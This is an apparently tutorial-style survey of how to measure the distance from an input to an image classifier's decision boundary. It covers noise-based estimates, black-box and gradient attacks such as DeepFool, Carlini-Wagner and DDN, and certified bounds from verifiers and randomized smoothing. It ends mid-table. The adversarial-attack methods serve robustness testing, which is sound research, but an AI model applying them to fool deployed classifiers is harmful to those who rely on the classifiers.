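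Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used it to predict the distance to the nearest error. They then compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error found by a gradient-guided search. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search covered distances only up to 1 and gave only upper bounds on the true distances, so the agreement is less exact than it may appear.

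Two of their examples show how far off the prediction can be for a single image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but the search found one at 0.159. (They give the flip rate as 0.21%, which should give a prediction of 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the flip rate into the class "miniature poodle" predicted a distance of 0.246, and the search reached that class at 0.189. But another search found the class "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" had been flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it.

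For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This limit does not apply to the original input, so in the sphere example the input can be 5.71 from the boundary while a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from it, within the limit of 0.23. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) applies a similar theorem to data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap, but in high dimensions even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator.

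### Searches that use only the predicted class

Random samples are more useful near the boundary than around the original input. Small random changes to the original input usually leave the predicted class the same, so most samples reveal little. At a point on the boundary, about half of all small changes land on each side, and the resulting classes show which way the boundary faces.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* uses small random steps to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. It first finds a point on the boundary by bisection, then tests many random steps from that point. It adds the steps that land in the other class and subtracts those that stay in the original one. Components along the boundary tend to cancel, while perpendicular components accumulate, so the sum approximates the normal.

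For a flat boundary and 3,072 features, 1,000 of these tests at the boundary point give an estimated normal whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.41. A line from the input in that direction would cross the boundary at about 2.4r. With 10,000 tests, the cosine rises to about 0.82 and the crossing distance falls to 1.2r. The best of 1,000 random directions from the input has a cosine of 0.058 and crosses at 17r.

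On a curved boundary, the normal at one point may differ from the normal at the point nearest to the input, so the search proceeds in rounds. Each round estimates the normal at the current boundary point, steps along it into the other class, and bisects back towards the input to find a closer boundary point. On a flat boundary with an exact normal, one round could shorten a distance of 82r to 1.4r if the step were as long as the current distance.

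Its predecessor, the Boundary Attack, takes small random steps along the boundary without estimating the normal, and keeps those that stay in the other class and move closer to the input. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes this attack as pioneering but extremely inefficient in its use of the classifier.

SignOpt treats the distance to the boundary as a function of the search direction. It tilts the current direction slightly in about 200 random ways and checks whether each tilt makes the boundary closer or farther. Each check requires only one predicted class, at the current distance along the tilted direction. If that class differs from the original, the boundary is closer in that direction. The search combines the results into an improved direction and repeats the process.

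For l-infinity distances, RayS searches only directions that change every feature by the same amount, up or down. It flips the sign of the change for large blocks of features, keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer, and then moves on to smaller blocks. Since none of these searches uses the classifier's gradients, misleading gradients can't make them miss a nearby boundary point, although they may still stop at one that isn't the nearest.

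### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

A short distance in one direction might mean that a narrow spike of another class extends close to the input. Paiton and colleagues investigated this for their 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one orthogonal to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The procedure is greedy, because it never revises an earlier direction to improve a later one.

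They report the accuracy that remains after perturbations of a given length along each direction. Dividing this by the accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of images for which each direction reaches the boundary within that length.

| Network and l2 length | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 46% | 12% |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 98% | 89% |
| Adversarially trained, 1 | 60% | 19% |
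| Adversarially trained, 2 | 97% | 81% |

In the ordinary network, most images therefore have at least ten orthogonal directions that reach the boundary within 0.25. A single flat boundary would not produce this pattern, because if the first direction pointed straight at the boundary, every orthogonal direction would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. If the first direction were slightly off, some later directions would cross, but much farther away. With an error of 10 degrees, the second crossing would be at 5.8r.

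To check whether the boundary is also close between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the first two directions found, then the first three, and so on, and located the boundary along each by bisection. The average distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. For one image in the ordinary network, it was only 0.093 in the 50-dimensional subspace. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large, continuous subspace, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sharp protrusions.

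These averages exclude every crossing outside the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Longer lines are more likely to leave the valid range, so the averages probably understate how far the boundary is in a typical direction. The evidence is stronger for the directions the optimiser found, because each leads to a valid image in another class.

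A random search can still easily miss a subspace of this size. Suppose the boundary were at distance r in every direction within a 50-dimensional subspace and flat in every direction perpendicular to it. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about √(50/3072), or 13%, of its length in that subspace, so it would cross the boundary at about 7.8r.

Curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues also help explain why the noise formula can work reasonably well for a boundary that isn't flat. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces from their optimiser than within random subspaces. Gaussian noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so strong curvature in a few dozen of them may have little effect on the flip rate.

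### The amount of boundary nearby

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* uses sampling to estimate how much boundary surrounds an input, which the distance to the nearest boundary point does not measure. Its method draws 100,000 random points from a chosen region, searches for a class change near each one, and records the share of points within a small distance ε of the boundary. The points within ε of the boundary form a layer whose volume, for small ε, is about 2ε times the boundary's surface area, so the share indicates how much boundary the region contains. The error in the estimated share depends on the number of samples, not the number of features, so random sampling works even in high dimensions.

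One experiment measured boundary volume in small boxes around the training images, using networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In convolutional networks, which suit image data, this volume was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the highest test accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets and training methods. A second measurement, taken around boundary points between training images of different classes, generally rose with dropout in the convolutional networks, so a smaller volume in one region doesn't imply a simpler boundary everywhere.

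The search behind these estimates takes a single gradient-guided step and can miss a nearby boundary. Each miss makes the volume estimate smaller, so the measured volume is a lower bound apart from sampling error. The search also measures ε in l-infinity, while the surface-area formula requires l2. The paper justifies the substitution with a theorem that the ratio between the two distances is almost constant for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions. By the dual-norm formula, the l2 distance is about √(2d/π) times the l-infinity distance, or 44 times for 3,072 features. (The paper gives the constant as √(2/π), without the factor of √d.)

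The published volumes are averages over many boxes, so they describe a network rather than one prediction. The same calculation for the box around a single input could distinguish between inputs with the same boundary distance. Suppose one input has a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.23 and another has nine boundaries at that distance. The shortest perturbation that changes the class is the same length for both, but random noise flips the second input's prediction almost nine times as often.

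## How do gradient-guided searches find a closer point?

A search with access to the network's gradient can compute which way the boundary faces at any point, while a search that uses only the predicted class needs hundreds of tests to estimate this. Unlike a line search, a gradient-guided search can also recompute the direction after every move.

These methods all tackle the same problem, known as minimum-norm search:

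minimise ‖δ‖ subject to k(x + δ) ≠ k(x), with x + δ a valid input.

The predicted class jumps at the boundary and has no useful gradient, so most methods use the score gap f, which is positive in the original class and negative outside it. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* why finding the closest point across the boundary is harder than finding a class change within a fixed radius. A search can scale down a perturbation that is too long, but no equally simple operation moves a point across a deep network's boundary.

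Suppose the input is at the origin and f(x) = 4 − 2x₁ − x₁x₂. The nearest boundary point is about (1.45, 0.76), at an l2 distance of 1.64. The boundary also has a second branch, whose nearest point is about (−2.44, −3.64), at a distance of 4.38. This second point is a local minimum, because any small move along its branch makes the perturbation longer. Nothing about the boundary nearby indicates that a closer point exists elsewhere, so every method below can get stuck at a point like this.

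### Repeated linearisation: DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the linear boundary would be, and repeats. With two classes and l2 distance, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method with a new direction at every step. With more classes, it computes the score gap and its gradient for each alternative class, estimates the distance to each pairwise boundary, and steps towards the closest. It stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

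They found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass per class to compute the gradients, so three steps with ten classes take about 33 passes. With 1,000 classes, each step would take about 1,000 passes, so the version in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lets the user limit how many classes to test. But when Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool for up to 100 steps on an MNIST network, it failed to change the class of about a quarter of the images.

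In the example, DeepFool's first step goes from the origin to (2, 0), which is on the boundary. DeepFool then multiplies this step by 1.02, giving a perturbation of length 2.04, about 25% longer than necessary. At (2, 0), the gap shrinks fastest in the direction (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the perturbation. Moving up along the boundary would therefore bring the point closer to the input, but DeepFool has already stopped.

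DeepFool can also step well past the boundary. In the ellipse example from the line search discussion, it would stop after one step at a distance of 1.11, although that step crosses the boundary at 0.697. Both errors occur because DeepFool takes the shortest step from the current point without accounting for the distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the shortest perturbation.

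### Pulling the search back towards the input: FAB

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary method (FAB) also linearises the boundary, but it repeatedly moves the search back towards the input. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used test of robustness.

At each step, FAB finds two points on the linearised boundary: pᵢ, the closest to the current point xᵢ, and qᵢ, the closest to the original input x. Its next point is a weighted average of a step towards each:

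xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)[xᵢ + η(pᵢ − xᵢ)] + α[x + η(qᵢ − x)].

The factor η is 1.05, so both steps go slightly past the linearised boundary. The weight α is the distance from xᵢ to that boundary divided by the sum of the distances from xᵢ and x to it, capped at 0.1. Both projections keep every feature within its valid range.

When the class changes, FAB records the point, moves 10% of the way back to the input, and continues. In the example, its first four steps all change the class, at distances of 2.10, 1.91, 1.80 and 1.74. The first point is slightly farther from the input than DeepFool's result, but the later steps move along the boundary towards the true nearest point.

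FAB runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the closest class-changing point it has found. Like DeepFool, it needs a gradient for every rival class, but a version that targets one chosen rival needs only one backward pass per step. The pull towards the input helps FAB move along the part of the boundary it has reached, but doesn't show whether another part is closer.

### A penalty for staying in the original class

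Another approach is to combine the length of the perturbation and the class condition into a single quantity. Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in their early work on adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed it into a much more accurate search. For l2 distance, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(f(x + δ), 0).

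The first term pulls the point towards the input, while the second pushes it towards the boundary and becomes zero once the point has crossed it. Carlini and Wagner target one class at a time, so their f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score.

The weight c has to be large enough for the push to overcome the pull. At a boundary point at distance d, the pull has size 2d and the push has size c‖∇f‖₂, so they balance when

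c = 2d / ‖∇f‖₂.

At the nearest boundary point in the example, the gradient has length 3.12, so c must be about 1.05. With c = 1, the minimum is at (1.33, 0.67), which is still in the original class.

The right weight depends on the distance and the slope, neither of which is known in advance. Rony and colleagues found that the best weights for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights, which makes sense if their boundaries are farther away.

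Carlini and Wagner therefore use bisection to find the weight c. Each run uses a larger c if the previous run failed to change the class and a smaller c if it succeeded. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) keeps the shortest successful perturbation from all the runs.

If the weight is too large, the first steps mostly reduce f and do little to limit the length of the perturbation. In the example, they head towards (2, 0), where DeepFool stopped. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful weight usually worked well. Its distance was within 5% of the best weight's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

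Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the class term, and the best gave distances about a third as long as the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, performed worst because its gradient was typically about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image but 2⁻¹ near the class-changing point. A weight large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end. The gap between logits changes much more steadily, so a single weight can work throughout.

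In their tests, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps (400,000 forward and backward passes in total) for each target class. Rony and colleagues used nine rounds and stopped a round early when it no longer made progress. They still averaged from about 21,000 gradients per image on ImageNet to 54,000 on MNIST.

For l-infinity distance, Carlini and Wagner had to change the length term. The l-infinity norm penalises only the largest change, so reducing the change to one feature can let the change to another grow, and the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. Each time the search gets all the changes below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and search again, stopping when a search fails to do so.

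Newer methods keep the penalty but try to set its weight with less computation. Augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual methods adjust the weight during a single run, raising it while the class condition fails and lowering it when the condition holds. *MiniFool* (2025), designed for physics data, measures each feature's change relative to its uncertainty. It multiplies all the uncertainties by an adjustable factor and tracks how the classification changes as the factor varies. The minimisation still takes more computation than many other searches.

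### A radius that shrinks and grows

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the method of Rony and colleagues, removes the penalty weight altogether. It keeps the perturbation at a chosen length ε and uses the gradient only to change its direction. Each step has three parts:

1. Add a step of length α to the perturbation, in the direction that most increases the classification loss.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point has changed class, or by 1 + γ if it hasn't.
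3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip any feature that is outside its valid range.

Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1, set γ to 0.05, and gradually reduce α from 1 to 0.01. They chose γ so that 100 consecutive successes would shrink the radius to about 0.006, close to the smallest possible change to one pixel value in an ordinary digital image.

In the example, DDN first changes the class on its eleventh step, at a radius of 1.71. By then the perturbation points in almost the right direction, because every step since the first has turned it upward. After that, the steps alternate between failing and succeeding to change the class. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length of the shortest successful perturbation approaches 1.64 over about 35 more steps.

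DDN stops after a fixed number of steps, usually between 100 and 1,000, and returns the shortest perturbation it found that changes the predicted class. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes. With 100 steps, it processed 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner search took over 35 hours on the same hardware.

The direction stops changing when the gradient lines up with the perturbation. This happens at the nearest boundary point, but it can also happen at a local minimum like the one on the second branch. Shrinking the radius there only makes the search go back and forth across the same part of the boundary.

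*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) extends the idea beyond l2. Its attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), has versions for l1, l2, l-infinity and l0, which counts how many features change. While DDN keeps the perturbation at exactly length ε, FMN allows any length up to ε and searches for the most confident misclassification within that limit.

*HO-FMN* (2024), a later method for tuning FMN, divides each iteration into an ε-step and a δ-step. The ε-step adjusts ε, the limit on the perturbation's length. After a success, the new limit is the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the length of the shortest class-changing perturbation so far. If the search fails after an earlier success, the new limit is (1 + γ)ε. The δ-step then follows the gradient and projects the result back within the limit. The search starts from the unchanged input with no limit, so it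 can move freely until it first gets near the boundary.

Like DDN, FMN runs for a fixed number of steps and needs two passes per step. It has more freedom in choosing a length, but it can still settle at a local minimum because it follows gradients computed near its current point.

### APGDmin: turning a fixed-radius attack into a distance search

Many robustness tests check only whether a class change exists within a fixed radius. A standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step to increase the classification loss and moves the result back inside the radius if it lands outside. Auto-PGD (APGD) improves on PGD by replacing the fixed step size with an adaptive schedule and adding automatic restarts, as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes.

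A successful APGD run gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, but the bound may be loose because APGD has no reason to shorten a perturbation that already fits within the radius. Measuring the distance by bisection would require a complete run at every radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead adjust the radius during a single run. They call the resulting method APGDmin, and it works as follows:

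1. Set the starting radius to the first-order estimate of the boundary distance, using the dual norm of the gradient.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result back within the current radius.
3. If the class has changed, shrink the radius towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, enlarge it.
4. Scale the next step size by the same factor as the radius.
5. At scheduled checkpoints, halve the step size and resume from the closest class-changing point.

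The radius adjustments shrink as the run continues. The rule for changing the radius comes from FMN, and the gradient steps come from APGD. For l1, the method also follows APGD in changing only the features with the largest gradients, since spreading a change over many features quickly increases its l1 length.

Scionis and colleagues run APGDmin for 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. They use one version with cross-entropy and another with a ratio of differences between logits. The ratio doesn't change if all the logits are multiplied by the same number. Both versions can miss the nearest boundary point. Resuming from the closest point found so far concentrates later steps around that point, which helps only if that part of the boundary contains the nearest point.

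### Restarts and runs towards each rival class

Each run can get stuck at a local minimum, so it can help to run the search again from a different starting point. Carlini and Wagner choose random starting points around the input, at distances no greater than the length of the shortest class-changing perturbation found so far. A different start gives different gradients and may lead to another part of the boundary. A poor start wastes computation but can't make the final answer worse, because the search keeps the shortest perturbation from all the runs.

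Another remedy, as with line searches, is to search separately towards each rival class, because the rival that looks easiest to reach may not be the closest. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every class and taking the closest result. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 999 searches, so they sampled 100 target classes instead.

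Scionis and colleagues use both remedies, adding five random restarts for solvers that support them and one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring rival classes. A targeted run counts as a success even if it ends in a class other than its target, since any change of class gives a valid upper bound on the distance. At 1,000 passes per run, the full set takes 15,000 passes per solver for each image.

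To find out which runs were worth their cost, they repeatedly gave more passes to the run that brought the results closest, per added pass, to the shortest distances found by the full set of solvers. They did this on 17 networks, most of them adversarially trained. With a total budget of 12,000 passes per image, the allocation was:

| Norm | Initial runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
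| l0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| l1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| l2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| l-infinity | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Repeated runs therefore received over 70% of the passes for every norm. Targeted runs were useful mainly for l0 and l2, and none were selected for any norm when the budget was only 4,000 passes. This allocation depends on the solvers and networks in the experiment, so it isn't a general rule for dividing the computation.

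Scionis and colleagues point out that extra runs can only lower the upper bound on the distance, so the search can sometimes stop early. Suppose an application requires a boundary distance of at least 0.5. If the first run finds a class change at 0.3, the input has failed and needs no further search. If the shortest perturbation found so far is 0.7, another run might still find one below 0.5.

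## Can the distance be bounded from below or computed exactly?

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove lower bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. They can compute the distance almost exactly for very small networks, and can often still prove a lower bound, called a certified radius, for larger ones.

### A ReLU network as a set of linear pieces

Most verifiers exploit the structure of ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). The unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Either way, the output is a linear function of z, so once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear. The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units form an activation region. Within each region, the boundary is flat, so the distance to it is easy to compute.

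Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and the score gap f:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ + 1, 0), f = 4 − h₁ − h₂.

At the origin, both units output 1, so f = 2. While both are active, f = 2 − 2x₁, which reaches zero at x₁ = 1. If only the first is active, f = 3 − x₁ − x₂, and the nearest zero in that region is (1, 2). The region where only the second is active is a mirror image, and f = 4 where neither is active. The l-infinity distance from the origin to the boundary is therefore 1.

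Checking every region quickly becomes impossible. The network studied in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) has only 72 hidden units but up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, activation patterns. Verifiers use two main methods to rule out many patterns at once.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, these constraints describe the unit exactly:

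h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The linear constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A solver can then minimise the length of the change subject to f ≤ 0. In l-infinity and l1, the length can also be written with linear constraints, which is one reason exact results are more common for these norms than for l2.

Branch-and-bound begins with a rough bound on f over all permitted changes and divides the problem only if that bound is inconclusive. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, obtain a bound by replacing each unit that could be either active or inactive with straight lines above and below its output. The upper line is

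h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, suppose each input can change by up to 0.9. Both values of z then range from −0.8 to 2.8, and the upper lines give f ≥ −0.2. This doesn't rule out a class change, although the true minimum of f is 0.2. A branch-and-bound verifier would now consider the two states of the first unit separately:

- If the first unit is inactive, f is at least 4 − 2.8 = 1.2.
- If it is active, the bound is still −0.2, so the verifier also splits on the second unit. This gives f ≥ 0.2 when both are active and f ≥ 1.2 when only the first is.

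Since f is positive in every case, 0.9 is a certified radius. Without splitting, the straight-line bound certifies a radius of only about 0.83.

### Why the problem is hard

Branch-and-bound may have to split on a large share of the units, and the number of cases can double with each split. No method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Weng and colleagues credit Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), whose verifier is *Reluplex*, with a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed class change takes one evaluation of the network, but a method that could always find a class change or rule one out in polynomial time would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

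Approximating the distance is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true l1 distance, where n is the number of units and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2.

Their proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. They build a network with one input for each set and one hidden unit for each element. Setting an input to 1 selects its set, and an element's unit outputs 1 if any selected set contains that element. The class changes only when every unit outputs 1. The l1 distance from the all-zeros input to a class change is therefore the smallest number of sets that cover the list. A good approximation of the distance would also approximate set cover well, which earlier work had shown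 to be hard. This proof assumes that inputs are 0 or 1, and a second proof extends the result to real-valued inputs.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into a distance

A typical verifier takes a radius and checks whether any change to the input within that radius alters the class. Bisection uses these results to narrow an interval containing the distance to the boundary. The interval initially runs from 0 to the length of a perturbation known to change the class. If the verifier proves robustness at the midpoint, that radius becomes the new lower end, and if it finds a class change, the upper end is lowered.

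Unlike bisection along a line, bisection over radii can't miss the first crossing. A class change within one radius also lies within every larger radius, so as the radius grows, the answer to whether it contains a class change switches only once, from no to yes.

Carlini and colleagues started from perturbations found by the Carlini-Wagner search and used Reluplex to repeatedly halve the interval containing the true distance, until its ends were within 0.001 of each other. On an ordinary network, the starting perturbations averaged 0.063 in l-infinity, which takes six halvings to reach that precision, and 7.551 in l1, which takes 13. If the verifier runs out of time, the interval is wider but still valid, because its lower end is a proven bound and its upper end is the size of a perturbation that changes the class.

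The hardest radii to test are usually those just below the true distance. In the two-unit example, the straight-line bound is enough to verify a radius of 0.8, but verifying 0.9 requires splitting. Bisection tests radii closer and closer to the true distance, so its later tests tend to take the most computation.

### A lower bound from the steepest slope

A simpler proof needs only a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score gap can change in any direction:

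f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖.

The class cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, so

d(x) ≥ f(x)/L.

With several rival classes, the smallest of these bounds applies. L depends on the norm, and for l-infinity it is the largest l1 norm of the gradient. In the two-unit example, the gradient is (−2, 0) when both units are active, (−1, −1) when only the first is, and (−1, 1) when only the second is. All three have an l1 norm of 2, so L = 2 and the bound is 2/2 = 1, which equals the true distance.

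In a large network, finding the smallest valid L is hard. A quick alternative is to find a valid L for each layer and multiply them. In the example, changing both inputs by up to 1 can change each z by up to 2, and changing both unit outputs by up to 2 can change f by up to 4. This gives L = 4 and a bound of only 0.5. This L is too cautious because raising x₂ raises one z and lowers the other, so no such change to the inputs can raise both by 2. These errors multiply with depth, so if each of seven layers doubled the estimate of L unnecessarily, the bound would be 128 times too small.

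Weng and colleagues measured how weak the layer-by-layer product is in practice. The table gives average l-infinity distances for 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The straight-line bounds come from their method Fast-Lin, and the shortest perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner search.

| Network | Product of layer limits | Straight-line bound | Exact distance | Shortest perturbation found |
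|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | – | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | – | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00007 | 0.022 | – | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | below 0.00001 | 0.0013 | – | 0.022 |

On the larger MNIST network, the straight-line bound is about 300 times the layer-by-layer bound, but the shortest perturbation found is almost seven times as long as the straight-line bound. On the CIFAR-10 network, it is 16 times as long. These results alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the bound being too low and how much from the search missing shorter perturbations.

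A second method, Fast-Lip, computes an upper limit L on the slope that holds only within a chosen radius ε of the input. L can be much smaller than a global limit, but the function may be steeper outside that radius, so the lower bound on the distance is the smaller of f(x)/L and ε. For the networks in the table, Fast-Lip gave weaker bounds than Fast-Lin.

Another solution is to control L during training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is at most 1. If the logit vector is 1-Lipschitz in l2, the difference between any two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. A logit margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, from a single evaluation.

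The constraint on L helps because training has to produce large score gaps without steep slopes. Rescaling an ordinary network's scores would not improve the bound, since it shrinks L and the score gap by the same factor. The bound can still be loose wherever the actual slope is below the limit, which is why signed distance classifiers are designed to have a gradient of length exactly 1.

### Randomized smoothing

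Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius without analysing the network's layers, but the radius belongs to a different classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the original network returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight l2 guarantee for it. If the original network returns the most common class with probability p > ½, the smoothed prediction stays the same within

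R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud. Among all regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses the most from this move has a flat edge perpendicular to δ. After the move, its share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The formula matches the noise estimate for a flat boundary, but here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any shape.

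In practice p is unknown and must be estimated from samples. The procedure first uses a small sample to choose the likely top class, then draws a larger, separate sample to calculate a lower confidence limit for p. If this limit is above one half, it replaces p in the formula. Otherwise, the procedure returns no certificate.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the top class. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.989, so the certified radius is 0.57. Using the observed share of 0.99 directly would give 0.58, but without the 99.9% confidence. The sample size also limits the radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies or about 2.5σ with 1,000, even if all the copies agree. Because a sample can be unrepresentative, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes these certificates as probabilistic guarantees.

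The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's prediction, not the original network's. In the earlier example, an input in 3,072 dimensions lies 0.05 from a ball of another class, and noise with σ = 0.1 almost never lands inside the ball. If all 100,000 noisy copies keep the original class, smoothing certifies a radius of 0.38, but a change slightly longer than 0.05 alters the original network's prediction. Both results are correct because the two classifiers have different boundaries. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing removes jagged parts of the original boundary, which can increase the robust radius.

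Anyone relying on the certificate must therefore also predict with the smoothed classifier, which means running the network on many noisy copies of each input. But smoothing works for networks of any design, provided they classify noisy inputs well. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. They reported that no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet at the time.

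### How close do searches come to the exact distance?

Carlini and colleagues compared the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner search with exact distances on two versions of a small MNIST network, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The network had three hidden layers of 24 units and classified 97% of digits correctly. For each network and norm, they measured the distance from each of ten images to each of the nine other classes, which made 90 tests. The table covers only the tests that Reluplex finished. The last column averages the percentage improvements from individual tests, so it differs from the percentage improvement in the average distance.

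| Network and norm | Tests finished | Search | Exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The search came fairly close to the exact distance on average, but in many tests the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter because the search had settled in a local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the nearest point fixed this, but starting with random steps did not help significantly. The errors also tended to affect several target classes for the same image. For an image of a 9 in the adversarially trained network, the exact perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than those from the search. Searching towards every rival class and keeping the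 shortest result may therefore still overestimate the boundary distance.

The unfinished tests could have larger or smaller errors. For the ordinary network in l-infinity, Reluplex ran out of time on more than half of the tests, and the six completed l1 tests are too few to support a conclusion. The exact results from Weng and colleagues suggest that the error can vary even between similar networks. On average, the search's distance was about 4% too long for their two-layer network and 19% for their three-layer one.

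Exact distances can also show whether adversarial training moves the boundary or only makes it harder for searches to find. Reluplex finished 35 of the l-infinity tests on both versions of the network. Across these, adversarial training increased the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, so the boundary had moved. In seven of the 35 tests, however, it had moved closer, by an average of 12.8%.

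### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since those experiments. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on equal-cost hardware. In the 2025 edition, participants had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The table shows how many tests it settled, by proof or counterexample.

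| Networks | Input features | Parameters | Tests settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
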